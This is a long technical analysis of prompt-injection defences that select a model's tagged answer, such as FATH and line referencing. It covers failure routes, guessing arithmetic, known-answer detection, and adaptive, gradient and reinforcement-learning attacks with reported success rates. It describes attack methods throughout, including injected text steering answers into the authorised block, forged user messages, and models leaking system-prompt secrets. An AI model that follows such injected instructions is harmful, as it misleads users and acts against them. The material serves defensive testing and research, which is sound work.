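| Well formed: one block with both the summary and the link | Both | Both | Both |

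When a response contains duplicate blocks, the outcome under the first two rules depends on the order in which the model writes them, and the attacker can request an order. The adaptive attack in the FATH paper included a request to put the injected answer before the user's. The paper doesn't specify which block its parser returns when there are several. A parser that returns the last one would stop this attack whenever the model writes two separate blocks in the requested order, but an attacker who knew the rule would ask for the reverse order.

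Referencing uses a fourth rule, which keeps every answer labelled line 1. If the model gives two answers that label, the user gets both, whatever their order.

The *last* rule does help in harmless cases. FATH's prompt asks for the answer "between" the opening and the closing authorised tag, and a model may repeat that phrase in its reasoning. The *first* rule would then return the word "and", while the *last* rule would return the summary. *Exactly one* would report an error even though the response is harmless.

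For an application that other people might attack, *exactly one* still seems the best choice, and it takes only a few lines:

```
find all opening and all closing authorised tags
if there is not exactly one of each: fail
if the closing tag comes before the opening tag: fail
if either tag lies inside another labelled block: fail
return the text between the two tags
```

Without the fourth line, which is easy to forget, the selector would find one complete block inside the unauthorised one and return the link. Reading an unclosed block to the end of the output is just as risky, because the unauthorised block usually comes next. No extraction rule can catch the error in the final row of the table, because the output is correctly formatted and only its content is wrong.

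### When the rule finds an error

An application that fails closed must not fall back on the raw output, which is likely to contain the response to the attacker's instruction. Asking a model to repair the output is little better, because the attacker's text would be included in the model's input again.

Running the whole request again with new tags is reasonable, within limits. Suppose that, under attack, a call produces a well-formed block with the attacker's answer in it with probability m, and a malformed output with probability f. If the code repeats the call until the output is well formed, and the calls are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability

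m / (1 − f).

For m = 2% and f = 50%, that is 4%. An attacker who can spoil the format nine times out of ten would raise it to 20% without changing m. Allowing only one retry would limit it to m(1 + f), or 3.8% in the same case, so the code should stop after one or two attempts.

A strict rule also lets an attacker deny the user an answer by getting the model to write a second block. For a page summary, no answer is usually better than a phishing link. But a missing answer does harm when a service has to respond, so the developer may need a fallback, such as handing the page to a person.

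Errors also happen without an attacker. When Chen and colleagues removed the two worked examples from their prompt, accuracy fell sharply for Qwen2-7B on two of three datasets and for Llama3.1-8B on one, mainly because the models did not keep to the format and the selector discarded correct answers. Including the examples largely solved this without loosening the extraction rule. A developer who sees many errors on clean pages should try better examples first.

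### The published designs side by side

Builders can combine these choices in ways that the published designs do not. For example, line labels that change with every request would work well with the *exactly one* rule, but Chen and colleagues tested changing labels only with the rule that keeps every match. The first three designs in the table use code to select between outputs, and the other three protect only the input.

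| Design | What the label marks | How long it is valid | Who labels the output | Injected instruction | Model calls | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATH | Source in the input, role in the output | One request | The model | Forbidden by the policy, answered in the example | One | Written first, then discarded |
| Referencing | Line | Fixed, or drawn from a vocabulary | The model | Answered | One | Not requested |
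| Signed-Prompt | Authorised command | Fixed for each user | The model, by choosing a code | Turned into an error code | Two | Not requested |
| Polymorphic prompts | Source | Drawn from a pool of 84 | No output label | To be ignored | One | Not requested |
| Per-request separators | Source | One request | No output label | To be ignored | One | Not requested |
| StruQ | Source | Fixed, and filtered out of the data | No output label | To be ignored, after training | One | Not requested |

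## What a matching tag proves, and what it does not

FATH takes its tags from message authentication but uses them for a different purpose. An ordinary message authentication code ties one exact text to a holder of the key. If the library protected its notices this way and an attacker changed "eight" to "six", the code would no longer match.

In FATH, the application computes the tags before the model responds, so they don't depend on the answer. The authorised tag for the library request is `19be64da` whether the model follows it with the summary, the attacker's link or nothing.

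A match shows that whoever wrote the tag had access to it. This rules out a block that an attacker wrote in advance, such as in a comment posted last week. But the model may have copied the attacker's words between the tags, and the match doesn't show which instruction the text answers.

Computing a real code over the answer would not help. If the application computed it after the model call, the code would show that nobody had changed the answer on its way to the user. If the model itself held the key and calculated HMAC correctly, it could authenticate the link just as well as the summary. In either case, the code is computed from the text and contains no information about why the model wrote it, which is the open question.

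### Four routes to failure

Neither the FATH paper nor Chen and colleagues break failures down by cause, but an attack on a selector can succeed in only four ways:

- **Known label (L).** The attacker guesses or learns the label and uses it in the external data.
- **Misassignment (M).** The model puts its answer to the injected instruction under the user instruction's label.
- **Misreading (S).** The selector returns text that does not belong to a properly formed authorised block, for instance because it accepts a block nested inside another one.
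- **Altered answer (A).** The external data changes the answer to the user instruction itself, so there is no separate answer to discard. On the library page, a comment might claim falsely that Sunday closing won't start until June, and the summary might repeat it.

The list is complete because the user sees only what the selector returns. If the attacker's content was outside a proper authorised block, the selector misread the output. If it was inside one, the attacker knew the label, the model put a separate answer there by mistake, or the content is part of the answer to the user.

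The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of the four:

P(failure) ≤ P(L) + P(M) + P(S) + P(A).

The bound holds even if the routes overlap or make each other more likely, because the sum then counts some cases twice. A link embedded in the summary could count as misassignment or as an altered answer, and the bound would hold either way. The probability of failure is also at least as large as the largest of the four routes' probabilities.

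In an invented example, misassignment has a probability of 2%, an altered answer 1%, misreading 0.1% and a known label one in 4.3 billion. The total then lies between 2% and 3.1%. A builder who doubled the length of the tag would make a correct guess billions of times less likely without measurably changing the total. Halving the probability of misassignment would lower the upper bound by one percentage point.

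Randomizing the tag reduces only P(L). An attacker who could have named a known, fixed label must instead describe the fresh tag by its function. This is less convenient, but a model that understands the prompt can follow the description.

### The arithmetic of guessing

A single guess at one of FATH's eight-digit tags is right about once in 4.3 billion times. With n equally likely labels and q independent tries, the chance of at least one match is

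1 − (1 − 1/n)^q.

For a million tries against FATH's tags, this comes to about 0.02%. An attacker would need roughly 3 billion tries for an even chance.

A pool of only 100 labels isn't much of an obstacle. After 1,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, and 69 tries are enough for an even chance. An attacker who knows the whole pool doesn't have to guess, because one long comment can contain a ready-made block for each label. The model still has to copy the matching block into its output for the attack to succeed.

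Small pools also cause accidental matches. If the code draws the authorised and unauthorised tags independently from 100 labels, they will be identical in one request out of 100 on average, and the selector won't be able to tell the two blocks apart. The code should therefore never draw the same label twice for one request.

A longer tag doesn't help if the attacker can learn it. If the tags are HMACs of predictable request numbers, an attacker who obtains the key can compute the tags for future requests. Tags drawn from the operating system's random number generator don't depend on such a key.

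Neither the 4.3 billion nor the pool of 100 affects misassignment, because the model always has the correct tag in its prompt.

### A secret in the same prompt: known-answer detection

The closest formal analysis of this weakness concerns a different defence. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, studied known-answer detection, which checks external data before the application's own model reads it. A separate detection model receives an instruction to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows, and then the external data. If the key is missing from the output, the model has presumably followed some other instruction, which must have come from the data. In symbols, the program flags the data x when

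k ∉ g(s(k) ⊕ x),

where g is the detection model, k the key and s(k) the instruction to repeat it.

Like response selection, this method uses the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. DataSentinel, a 2025 version, trains the detection model to follow them more readily, and it reported almost perfect accuracy against existing attacks.

The method assumes that the key can appear in the output only if the model has followed the instruction to repeat it. Choudhary and colleagues accept that an attacker won't guess the key. Their example key has seven capital letters, which allow about 8 billion combinations, more than FATH's tags allow. But the key is in the same prompt as the injected text, and the injected text can refer to the key without containing it. A model can therefore follow the injected instruction and still output the key.

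They express the consequence as a sum. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detection model follows the instruction to repeat the key despite the injection, and ε₂ the probability that it follows the injected instruction. Against an ordinary attack, only the first case leads to a miss. If the injected instruction itself results in the key, both do:

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂.

A detector that always followed one instruction or the other would miss every such attack. Training like DataSentinel's lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂, so it can't solve the problem.

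The experiments support this. The attacker knew the wording of the detection instruction but not the key, and had no access to the model's weights. DataSentinel's detector caught fewer than 13% of the attacks for six of seven injected tasks, and as few as 1.5% for one of them (1.33% in the results table). It did best on summarisation, the task used in its training, where it caught 53.5%. Up to 88% of attacks both passed the detector and got the application's model to do the attacker's task.

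Choudhary and colleagues also argue that training made the model worse at detecting attacks, since the untrained model missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of the same attacks. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the untrained model also flagged between 79% and 100% of clean inputs, and a detector that flags nearly everything will miss few attacks.

They see no easy fix. Training on these attacks leaves countless rewordings uncovered. Hiding the detection instruction doesn't stop an attacker from writing text that has one effect after that instruction and another after the user's. Checking every slice of the data separately soon takes too much computation. They advise against relying on any detector that has to follow the injected instruction.

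### Where the comparison with response selection breaks down

In FATH, Wang and colleagues similarly assume that the tags "remain secret to attackers" because they change with every query. The person who wrote the library comment doesn't know the authorised tag, but the comment ends up in a prompt that contains it several times. The comment can therefore refer to the place for the user's answer without quoting the tag.

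But the key and the tag play different parts. In known-answer detection, the appearance of the key decides the whole matter, and the application then gives the unfiltered data to a second model. In response selection, every correct output contains the authorised tag, so its appearance alone gains the attacker nothing. The injected answer has to be in the right place. The probability of misassignment is a product:

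P(M) = P(F) · P(W | F),

where F means that the model answers the injected instruction, and W that it puts this answer in the authorised block.

Against Choudhary and colleagues' attack, known-answer detection fails as soon as F occurs. A selector can still work after F, because the prompt gives the model another place for the injected answer and FATH's demonstrations show the model putting it there. The attacker has to overcome this too. The 1.5% detection rate therefore can't be used to estimate how well a selector would perform, especially since it comes from a model trained to follow injected instructions.

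The reason secrecy can't guarantee the outcome does carry over. The developer tells the model where to put the answer to an injected instruction, and the attacker can tell it to put the answer somewhere else. These instructions conflict just as two competing "ignore" instructions do, except that the conflict is now about where the answer goes. How often the attacker succeeds has to be measured, and the 54% that Weng and colleagues reached on GPT-5-Chat shows that it can happen often.

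Unlike a random key, which has no meaning, a reference such as "line 1" is a true or false claim about where an instruction appears. A model that has fully obeyed the library comment can still label its answer correctly by reporting the line the comment is on, so the attacker must also get the model to misreport that line. This is a different task from getting it to repeat a key, and may or may not be harder.

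### A correct label on an altered answer

All of this concerns separate answers, which a selector can at least try to discard. But an attacker can also do without an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions the department head's approval. The request is normal, and what matters is whether the department head really approved it.

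One test used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed some authority for its request, such as a company policy, and the other did not. Two injection detectors from Meta could hardly distinguish them, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors were given only the email, not what the user had allowed, so they had little information to judge by. But a filter that looks for typical injection wording has the same limitation.

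*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks through data as a separate class from injected instructions. It reports that such attacks cause unintended actions in browser and coding agents, including Claude in Chrome, Codex and Gemini CLI.

If the library comment about Sunday closing is false, the model can answer the right instruction under the right label, and the selector can work perfectly, but the summary can still be false. The model shouldn't simply ignore the comment either, since a librarian might have posted it as a genuine correction.

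Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this dilemma into a proof. They consider two situations that look identical to the system, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has created the same appearance. The system must act with the same probability p in both, so it wrongly holds back in the first with probability 1 − p and wrongly acts in the second with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. They note that the proof does not show that such a pair always exists. In the library example, checking the official timetable would distinguish the two situations. A selector can't tell them apart, because a label adds no evidence about opening hours.

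Forged user messages fall between an altered answer and misassignment. In another of their experiments, an attacking model rewrote emails up to 15 times to make an email assistant send a message the user had not authorised. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user, which the assistant took to be real. They did not test a selector. With FATH's tags, a model that accepted the forged message would probably treat the request as authorised. With line references, it might accept the forgery but still cite the line where it appears, and the selector would then remove the answer.

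### Conditions for trusting the selection

Each route calls for its own condition, and a builder can't be equally sure of all four:

| Route | Condition | How a builder can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Known label | The label is long, random, new for each request and absent from any log an attacker can read | By calculation and a review of who can read the logs |
| Misreading | The selector searches only the model's output, accepts exactly one authorised block and fails closed | By reviewing and testing a few lines of code |
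| Misassignment | The model keeps to the labels even when the external data argues against them | Only by measurement, for one model and prompt at a time |
| Altered answer | A false statement in the data does little harm, or another source confirms it | By looking at the task and how people use the answer |

Randomness and strict code can bring P(L) and P(S) close to zero, but not P(M) or P(A). Several works from 2026 address whether anything could guarantee that those two are zero.

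Pant and colleagues use their formula for telling trusted from untrusted text as one step in a longer proof about control decisions, such as whether a model refuses a request or permits a tool call. Two versions of an untrusted text that mean the same should lead to the same decision, even if one has unusual characters or a meaningless string at the end. But the untrusted text influences the decision through the model's attention mechanism, the model can't identify the source of a text without error, and training covers only finitely many of the endless possible versions. Good behaviour on the versions in training therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

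The last step of the proof goes further and concludes that the property fails on some version outside the training set. That does not follow, because a model that refused every request would make the same decision for all versions. So the argument supports the claim that training can't guarantee the property, but not the claim that every model will fail.

It also still depends on the assumption that trusted and untrusted text overlap inside the model. Pant and colleagues measured the distance between the two kinds of text in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it grew up to the eighth layer, then shrank. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, can be small for two groups that lie close together without overlapping, so it doesn't establish whether the two overlap.

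The proof exempts decisions made by an external program, provided that the model's internal states don't directly control them. A selector only partly meets this condition, because its search is ordinary code but the model's internal states determine which label goes with which answer. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the selector misreading a label, but it still applies to the model attaching a label to the wrong answer.

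In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that rewrites prompts before the model reads them can't make every prompt safe, given three assumptions: the program leaves safe prompts unchanged, similar prompts get similar rewrites, and a path of gradual changes leads from safe prompts to unsafe ones. The program leaves every prompt on the safe part of this path unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at the boundary unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe.

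This proof doesn't apply to response selection, because Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude filters that work on the output, and FATH adds tags to safe prompts as well. The gradual path is also an idealisation, since real prompts consist of separate tokens, although Bhatt and colleagues prove a related result without it. The trilemma is therefore no reason to reject a selector or to trust one.

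*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what one can prove from what one can only measure. In the system it describes, code outside the model ranks each input by the channel it arrives on. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. The code uses these ranks to choose the task and permit outside actions, whatever the text contains. A check of 8,729 input configurations found none in which a low-ranking input could change the task or trigger an action, and a short proof extends the result to inputs of any depth.

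The text of the answer has no such guarantee. The system removes commands from low-ranking text and encloses each input in markers with a fresh random string. Shkolnikov notes that an attacker can't forge the string, but describes the markers as "only an instruction" that lowers the attack rate. The whole system resisted 94% of fixed attacks, compared with 27% without it, and 87% of adaptive attacks. The adaptive result comes from 30 scenarios per type of attacker, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 70% and 95%.

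Under one of Shkolnikov's rules, anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest trust rank among them, and only a token that never passes through the content can raise that rank. FATH's authorised tag resembles such a token, but the model reads and copies it in the same pass in which it reads the attacker's text. The summary of the library page therefore ranks no higher than the comment below the notice, even with a matching tag. The application can show the summary to the user, but it shouldn't follow an instruction in the authorised block to open a link or renew a card.

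## Testing against an attacker who knows the design

How often a model puts an injected answer under the wrong label depends on the attack, and attackers who know more can design better attacks. The least informed attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses static templates. A better informed attacker has read the prompt template and the selector's code but can't see the current request's tags. An attacker who also has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a text make a chosen output more likely.

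### Relying on a private design

Chen and colleagues designed referencing with the least informed attacker in mind, who in their threat model writes attacks by hand without knowing the model, the system prompt or the defence. They call adaptive attacks "highly impractical" because most developers don't publish these details.

The visitor who comments on the library page never receives the assistant's prompt, but can ask for a summary of the page, see how the assistant handles the comment, then edit the comment and try again. Chen and colleagues have also published their code and their complete prompt, including the label of line 1, so an attacker who suspects that the assistant uses referencing can try that label.

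System prompts also leak. Somebody extracted the whole system prompt of Bing Chat in 2023, as Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) recall in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets into the system prompts of recent models and had each model attack a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all three within ten rounds of ten attacks, even with the providers' default safety settings on.

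One experiment shows roughly how much it helps to keep a defence's design private. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the model twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the second time. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from an injected instruction. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B with an automated search. The search reached a success rate of 76% with no information about the defence and 95% with full information from the paper and code. Keeping MELON private would have made some difference, but most attacks would still have succeeded.

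Nasr and colleagues therefore follow an old rule of computer security, citing Kerckhoffs (1883), that a test should assume the attacker knows the design. A defence can still have secrets under this rule, but they should be easy to replace, like a tag that lasts for one request.

The static attacks that Chen and colleagues ran on random labels don't measure misassignment. An attack that did would have to refer to the label of line 1 by its function, and they report no such test. Their results therefore don't show how well referencing would work against an attacker who has read the template.

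### Knowing the template but not the tags

Wang and colleagues tested FATH against an attacker who knows its design. They wrote a separate adaptive attack for each defence in their comparison, mostly by extending the combined attack. The version for FATH imitates the boundaries around the data with invented tags and asks the model to include its answer to the injected instruction in the authorised section. The invented tags are wrong because the attacker can't know the real ones, but the request doesn't depend on the real ones.

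These are the success rates in per cent, with 100 cases for each figure:

| Defence | Llama 3, URL | Llama 3, question | Llama 3, classif. | GPT-3.5, URL | GPT-3.5, question | GPT-3.5, classif. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 98 | 72 | 61 | 70 | 84 |
| Instructional | 52 | 84 | 73 | 84 | 99 | 97 |
| Isolation | 67 | 93 | 64 | 69 | 100 | 96 |
| In-context learning | 45 | 73 | 66 | 33 | 57 | 72 |
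| Sandwich | 35 | 39 | 33 | 47 | 66 | 63 |
| FATH | 26 | 34 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Llama 3, the attack succeeded against FATH in 91 of 300 attempts, compared with 5 for the static combined attack. Without a defence, 230 attempts had succeeded. FATH prevented about 98% of those successes under the static attack, but only about 60% once the attack mentioned the authorised section. It did only slightly better than the sandwich defence, which let through 107 of 300, and the difference could be due to chance.

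On GPT-3.5, FATH stopped all 300 attempts, while the sandwich defence let through 176. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, and it does show that FATH can work much better than its suppressive parts alone. But the result comes from one hand-written attack template on one model. The same template succeeded in nearly a third of cases on Llama 3, so the outcome depends on how the model resolves two conflicting requests about the authorised block, and different wording might have changed the result on GPT-3.5.

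The quality of the hand-written attacks is also a problem for the baselines. On Llama 3, the adaptive attacks on the instructional warning and the sandwich succeeded slightly less often in total than the static combined attack, and the adaptive attack on isolation succeeded exactly as often. An attacker who knows a defence can always fall back on the static attack, so a lower figure means the adaptive attack was poorly chosen. The measured differences between defences therefore partly reflect the quality of the attacks used on them.

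Wang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on InjecAgent, a benchmark that simulates agents with tools, using 510 cases in which the attacker aims to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment. No attack succeeded against FATH on either model. This is surprising for Llama 3, which failed on almost a third of the text tasks. The agent tests used a different prompt, and the attacker had to obtain a usable tool call rather than just an answer. Either difference could explain the result.

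### A second team attacks FATH

Weng and colleagues tried two new attacks on much newer models, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the question-answering and web-address tasks from the FATH evaluation. They designed both attacks to get the injected content into the authorised block even if the model had noticed the injection. Neither attack needed the actual tag. The first gave the model a reason to include the content in its trusted answer, and the second added directions about what belonged in each block.

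| Attack | Task | GPT-5-Chat | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Question | 33% | 22% |
| First | Web address | 5% | 42% |
| Second | Question | 54% | 49% |

They report no web-address results for the second attack. FATH's warning line, which the selector ignores, gave no protection.

Better models didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues expected FATH to improve as models got better at following instructions, and it apparently did against ordinary attacks on agents, none of which succeeded on GPT-5-Chat. But a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be more likely to follow the attacker's directions about the output format. Nobody ran the same attack on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-5-Chat, so the 0% and the 54% don't show that newer models are worse. They show only that a 0% result against one template may not hold for another template and model.

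Under the first attack, GPT-5-Chat was also the weaker of the two models on questions but by far the stronger on web addresses, perhaps because it is more cautious about unknown links than about harmless facts. If so, some of its resistance comes from its safety training and would not apply when the attacker's goal looks harmless. A builder who tested only links on GPT-5-Chat would see a 5% attack success rate and might consider the defence adequate.

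Weng and colleagues propose their own defence and discuss these attacks to explain why a model's output shouldn't decide what an application may do. That gave them a reason to look hard for attacks, which is useful in a test, but less reason to adapt FATH's prompts to the newer models. They also don't report the number of cases or the success rates without a defence. If they used 100 cases per task, as Wang and colleagues did, the 54% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The exact rates are uncertain, but even a much lower true rate would be too high for an application that reads public web pages.

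### Having the model's weights

Gradient attacks start with a string of tokens next to the injected instruction. With access to the weights, a program can calculate which token replacements would make a chosen target output more likely. It tries many of them, keeps the best and repeats. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

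Wang and colleagues used a related method on Llama 3, with an injected instruction to print one particular word. They optimised the string to make the model print that word inside the authorised tags. Because FATH's tags change, they used five sets of tags in the optimisation so that the string wouldn't depend on any one set. The attack succeeded 70% of the time without a defence and never with FATH.

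Wang and colleagues are wrong to call this the worst case. Their own hand-written attack had succeeded about 30% of the time on the same model, and an attacker who has the weights can also use any attack that works without them. The two attacks had different goals, but printing one word doesn't seem harder than answering an unrelated question. The search most likely scored 0% because it missed attacks that exist.

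The target may have made the search harder than necessary. In the printed example, the target is only the tagged word. FATH's demonstrations teach the model to begin with a verdict and a block of reasoning, so this output would be unusual from its first token. A target that kept the usual opening and changed only the content of the authorised block might have been easier to reach.

For referencing, Chen and colleagues used GCG and AutoDAN, another gradient method, on 208 cases of direct injection. The success rates are in per cent:

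| Defence | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | Qwen2 7B, GCG | Qwen2 7B, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.27 | 60.58 | 88.94 | 89.42 |
| Spotlighting | 17.79 | 25.48 | 41.83 | 47.12 |
| Sandwich | 24.04 | 31.25 | 32.21 | 40.38 |
| StruQ | 2.88 | 5.77 | 10.10 | 14.42 |
| Referencing | 3.85 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 8.65 |

Referencing did far better than the other prompt defences and about as well as StruQ. On Llama 3, the two allowed 8 and 6 successful GCG attacks. Against referencing, both gradient attacks still succeeded more often than static attacks, whose success rate never exceeded 2.88% on these cases and models.

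The figures probably understate the danger, because the attacker in this experiment knows the model but not necessarily the defence. Chen and colleagues set the target to "the desired adversarial response" and don't mention adding the label of line 1. If the target had no label, the search was optimising for an answer to the injected instruction, which referencing allows anyway and the selector deletes unless the model happens to mislabel it. A search aimed at the selector would have targeted the same response *under the label of line 1*.

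The effectiveness of gradient attacks also varies a lot between models, even without a defence. In an experiment by Weng and colleagues, GCG raised the success rate on an undefended Llama3-8B agent from 3% to 84%, but left it at 33% on Vicuna-7B. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly with text.

Their result for StruQ shows that a low GCG figure can be misleading. They trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each successful attack, and let it write text to put before the data. It succeeded in every case they tested. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two StruQ experiments used different tasks and Chen and colleagues had trained their version only on the naive attack. Even so, 2.88% isn't a reliable measure of StruQ's resistance to a determined attacker, and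 the 3.85% for referencing deserves the same caution.

### Longer searches against other defences

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, attacked 12 defences, none of which was a response selector. Their automated text attacks repeatedly propose candidates, score the results and use the best to improve the next proposals. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

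Several of them resemble parts of FATH. On AgentDojo, static attacks against spotlighting and the sandwich succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. DataSentinel, the detector with a secret key that Choudhary and colleagues studied, also failed. An attacking model learned to redefine the user's task so that the application did the attacker's task instead, with an accuracy above 80%. This attack is worth trying on a selector, because the model might treat the attacker's version of the task as the user instruction and label its answer accordingly.

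They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. So a failed automated search is no substitute for the designers spending an afternoon trying to break their own defence by hand.

*PISmith* automates the attack with fewer resources. Its attacker is a small model with 4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning on 100 question-answering cases. The attacker has access only to the defended model's responses. They tested it on 13 benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta fine-tuned to resist injections. A single attempt succeeded 87% of the time on average, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly every case. Static attacks succeeded 4% to 7% of the time on average.

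Training the attacking model was difficult at first because almost every attempt failed, which left it little to learn from. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it kept repeating the few texts that had worked, and a single attempt succeeded only 5% of the time. *PISmith* rewards variety while successes are rare and gives each success more weight. A tester who finds nothing with a standard tool may therefore have used too weak an attacker to show that the defence is strong.

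The researchers tested seven other defences, including the sandwich, the instructional warning and DataSentinel, but again did not test a response selector. No defence combined good resistance with good performance on clean inputs.

Deep and colleagues, most of them from the security company Swept AI, tested nine configurations meant to keep secrets in a system prompt from leaking. The attacker was a user talking directly to the model. An attacking model wrote ten attacks per round and developed the best ones further, for up to 500 rounds. Input filtering failed first, in round 39. Delimiters lasted until round 84 and the sandwich defence until round 277. The failures came suddenly, after long periods with little or no leakage.

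Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing, through 15,000 attacks. This filter is ordinary code that blocks a response if it contains pieces of the system prompt. When Deep and colleagues removed it from the configuration with all the defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused leaks, but only of fragments.

This result is weaker evidence for response selection, which also relies on code outside the model, because the filter's task is easier. The filter is given the secret text in advance and can search the response for it, regardless of how the model behaves. The attacker's answer isn't known in advance, so a selector has to rely on the label that the model attached. The result supports checks in code when the code has enough information to decide without the model. An application could add such a check after the selector, for instance by blocking any link whose domain isn't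 on an approved list.

The perfect score is also partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Their scoring program searched for the secrets as exact strings, ignoring capitalisation, and the filter searched for pieces of the same text. If a model had spelled a secret backwards, both would probably have missed it. Swept AI sells tools for verifying AI systems, and Deep and colleagues recommend them, so an outside replication with a different measure of success would be valuable.

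### Building a test for a selector

A test for a selector should give the attacker everything except the current tags and the key that generates them. That includes the full prompt, the worked examples, the selector's code and the name of the model. Static attacks are still useful as a quick check, because a defence that fails against them needs no further testing.

The four routes to failure need separate tests, since a single attack success rate would mix them together:

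| Route | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Known label | Puts tags from earlier requests into the data, then repeats the test with the current tag | Old tags work better than invented ones |
| Misassignment | Searches for attacks that refer to the authorised block without its tag | The selected answer contains the answer to the injected instruction |
| Misreading | Feeds the selector handwritten outputs with missing, duplicate, nested and unclosed blocks | The selector returns anything from a malformed output |
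| Altered answer | Puts a false statement into the data without any instruction | The selected answer repeats it as fact |

The test for misreading doesn't need a model, so a developer can run thousands of cases whenever the code changes. In the test for a known label, the run with the current tag is a deliberate worst case. If attacks that include the tag succeed no more often than attacks without it, the application's protection doesn't depend on keeping the tag secret.

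Misassignment needs most of the testing effort. Testers can search for attacks using either the evolutionary method of Deep and colleagues or the training in *PISmith*, and a person should try as well. Seeing the raw output helps the search greatly, because the tester can give partial credit to an attack that gets the model to answer the injected instruction, but in the wrong block. This avoids the problem in *PISmith*, where nearly every early attempt scored zero. A real attacker usually sees only the selected answer, so a separate run without access to the raw output gives a more realistic estimate.

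The tester should set the query budget in advance and report how the success rate changes as the number of queries grows. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, a 25-round test would have found a full leak only in the undefended baseline. The sandwich defence held for about 2,770 attacks, so a budget of a few hundred is too small to be reassuring. Deep and colleagues seem to have run only one campaign against most defences, and another might have succeeded much earlier or later.

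The search and the final measurement should use different cases. Otherwise the tester picks the attack that happened to do best on one set of pages and then measures it on the same pages, which exaggerates its success. The final measurement should also include ordinary pages of realistic length, since the Alpaca inputs in the FATH tests were often very short.

Testing must cover several models and several kinds of goal, because the ranking of GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed between goals involving questions and goals involving links. Developers who rely on a hosted model should repeat the test when the provider changes the version.

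For every case, the log should contain the raw output as well as the selected one. Suppose that a test of 1,000 attacked requests gives these results, which are invented:

| Raw output | Selected output | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer to the user | Clean | 620 |
| Injected answer outside the authorised block | Clean | 310 |
| Injected answer inside the authorised block | Attack succeeds | 40 |
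| Malformed | Error | 30 |

The attack success rate is 4%. Among the 970 well-formed outputs, the model answered the injected instruction 350 times (36%) and put 40 of those answers (11%) in the authorised block. The selector removed the other 310.

Suppose another model answers the injected instruction only 50 times and puts 40 of those answers in the authorised block. The attack success rate is also 4%, but the protection comes almost entirely from how rarely the model answers the injected instruction, since the selector catches only one injected answer in five. The final outputs alone don't show this difference, but an attack that made the model answer more often would do much more damage to the second system.

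Errors need their own column because a selector that always fails would show an attack success rate of zero despite being useless. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a successful attack. For a link, a string search in the selected output is usually enough. For free text, testers often use another language model as a judge, but Nasr and colleagues found that attacks can fool such judges too, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Reading a sample of the apparent failures would also catch successful attacks that the judge missed.

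### How many attempts a test needs

If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a test without a single success, the upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works well for large n:

| Attempts without a success | Upper limit for the success rate |
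|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 510 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to each zero for FATH on GPT-3.5, the second to the three adaptive tests on that model combined, and the third to the agent tests with 510 cases.

Small rates matter because an attacker can try again. With a success rate of 0.5% and 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

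A test with 100 attempts would probably miss an attack that succeeds 0.5% of the time, since the chance of seeing no success is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A tester needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

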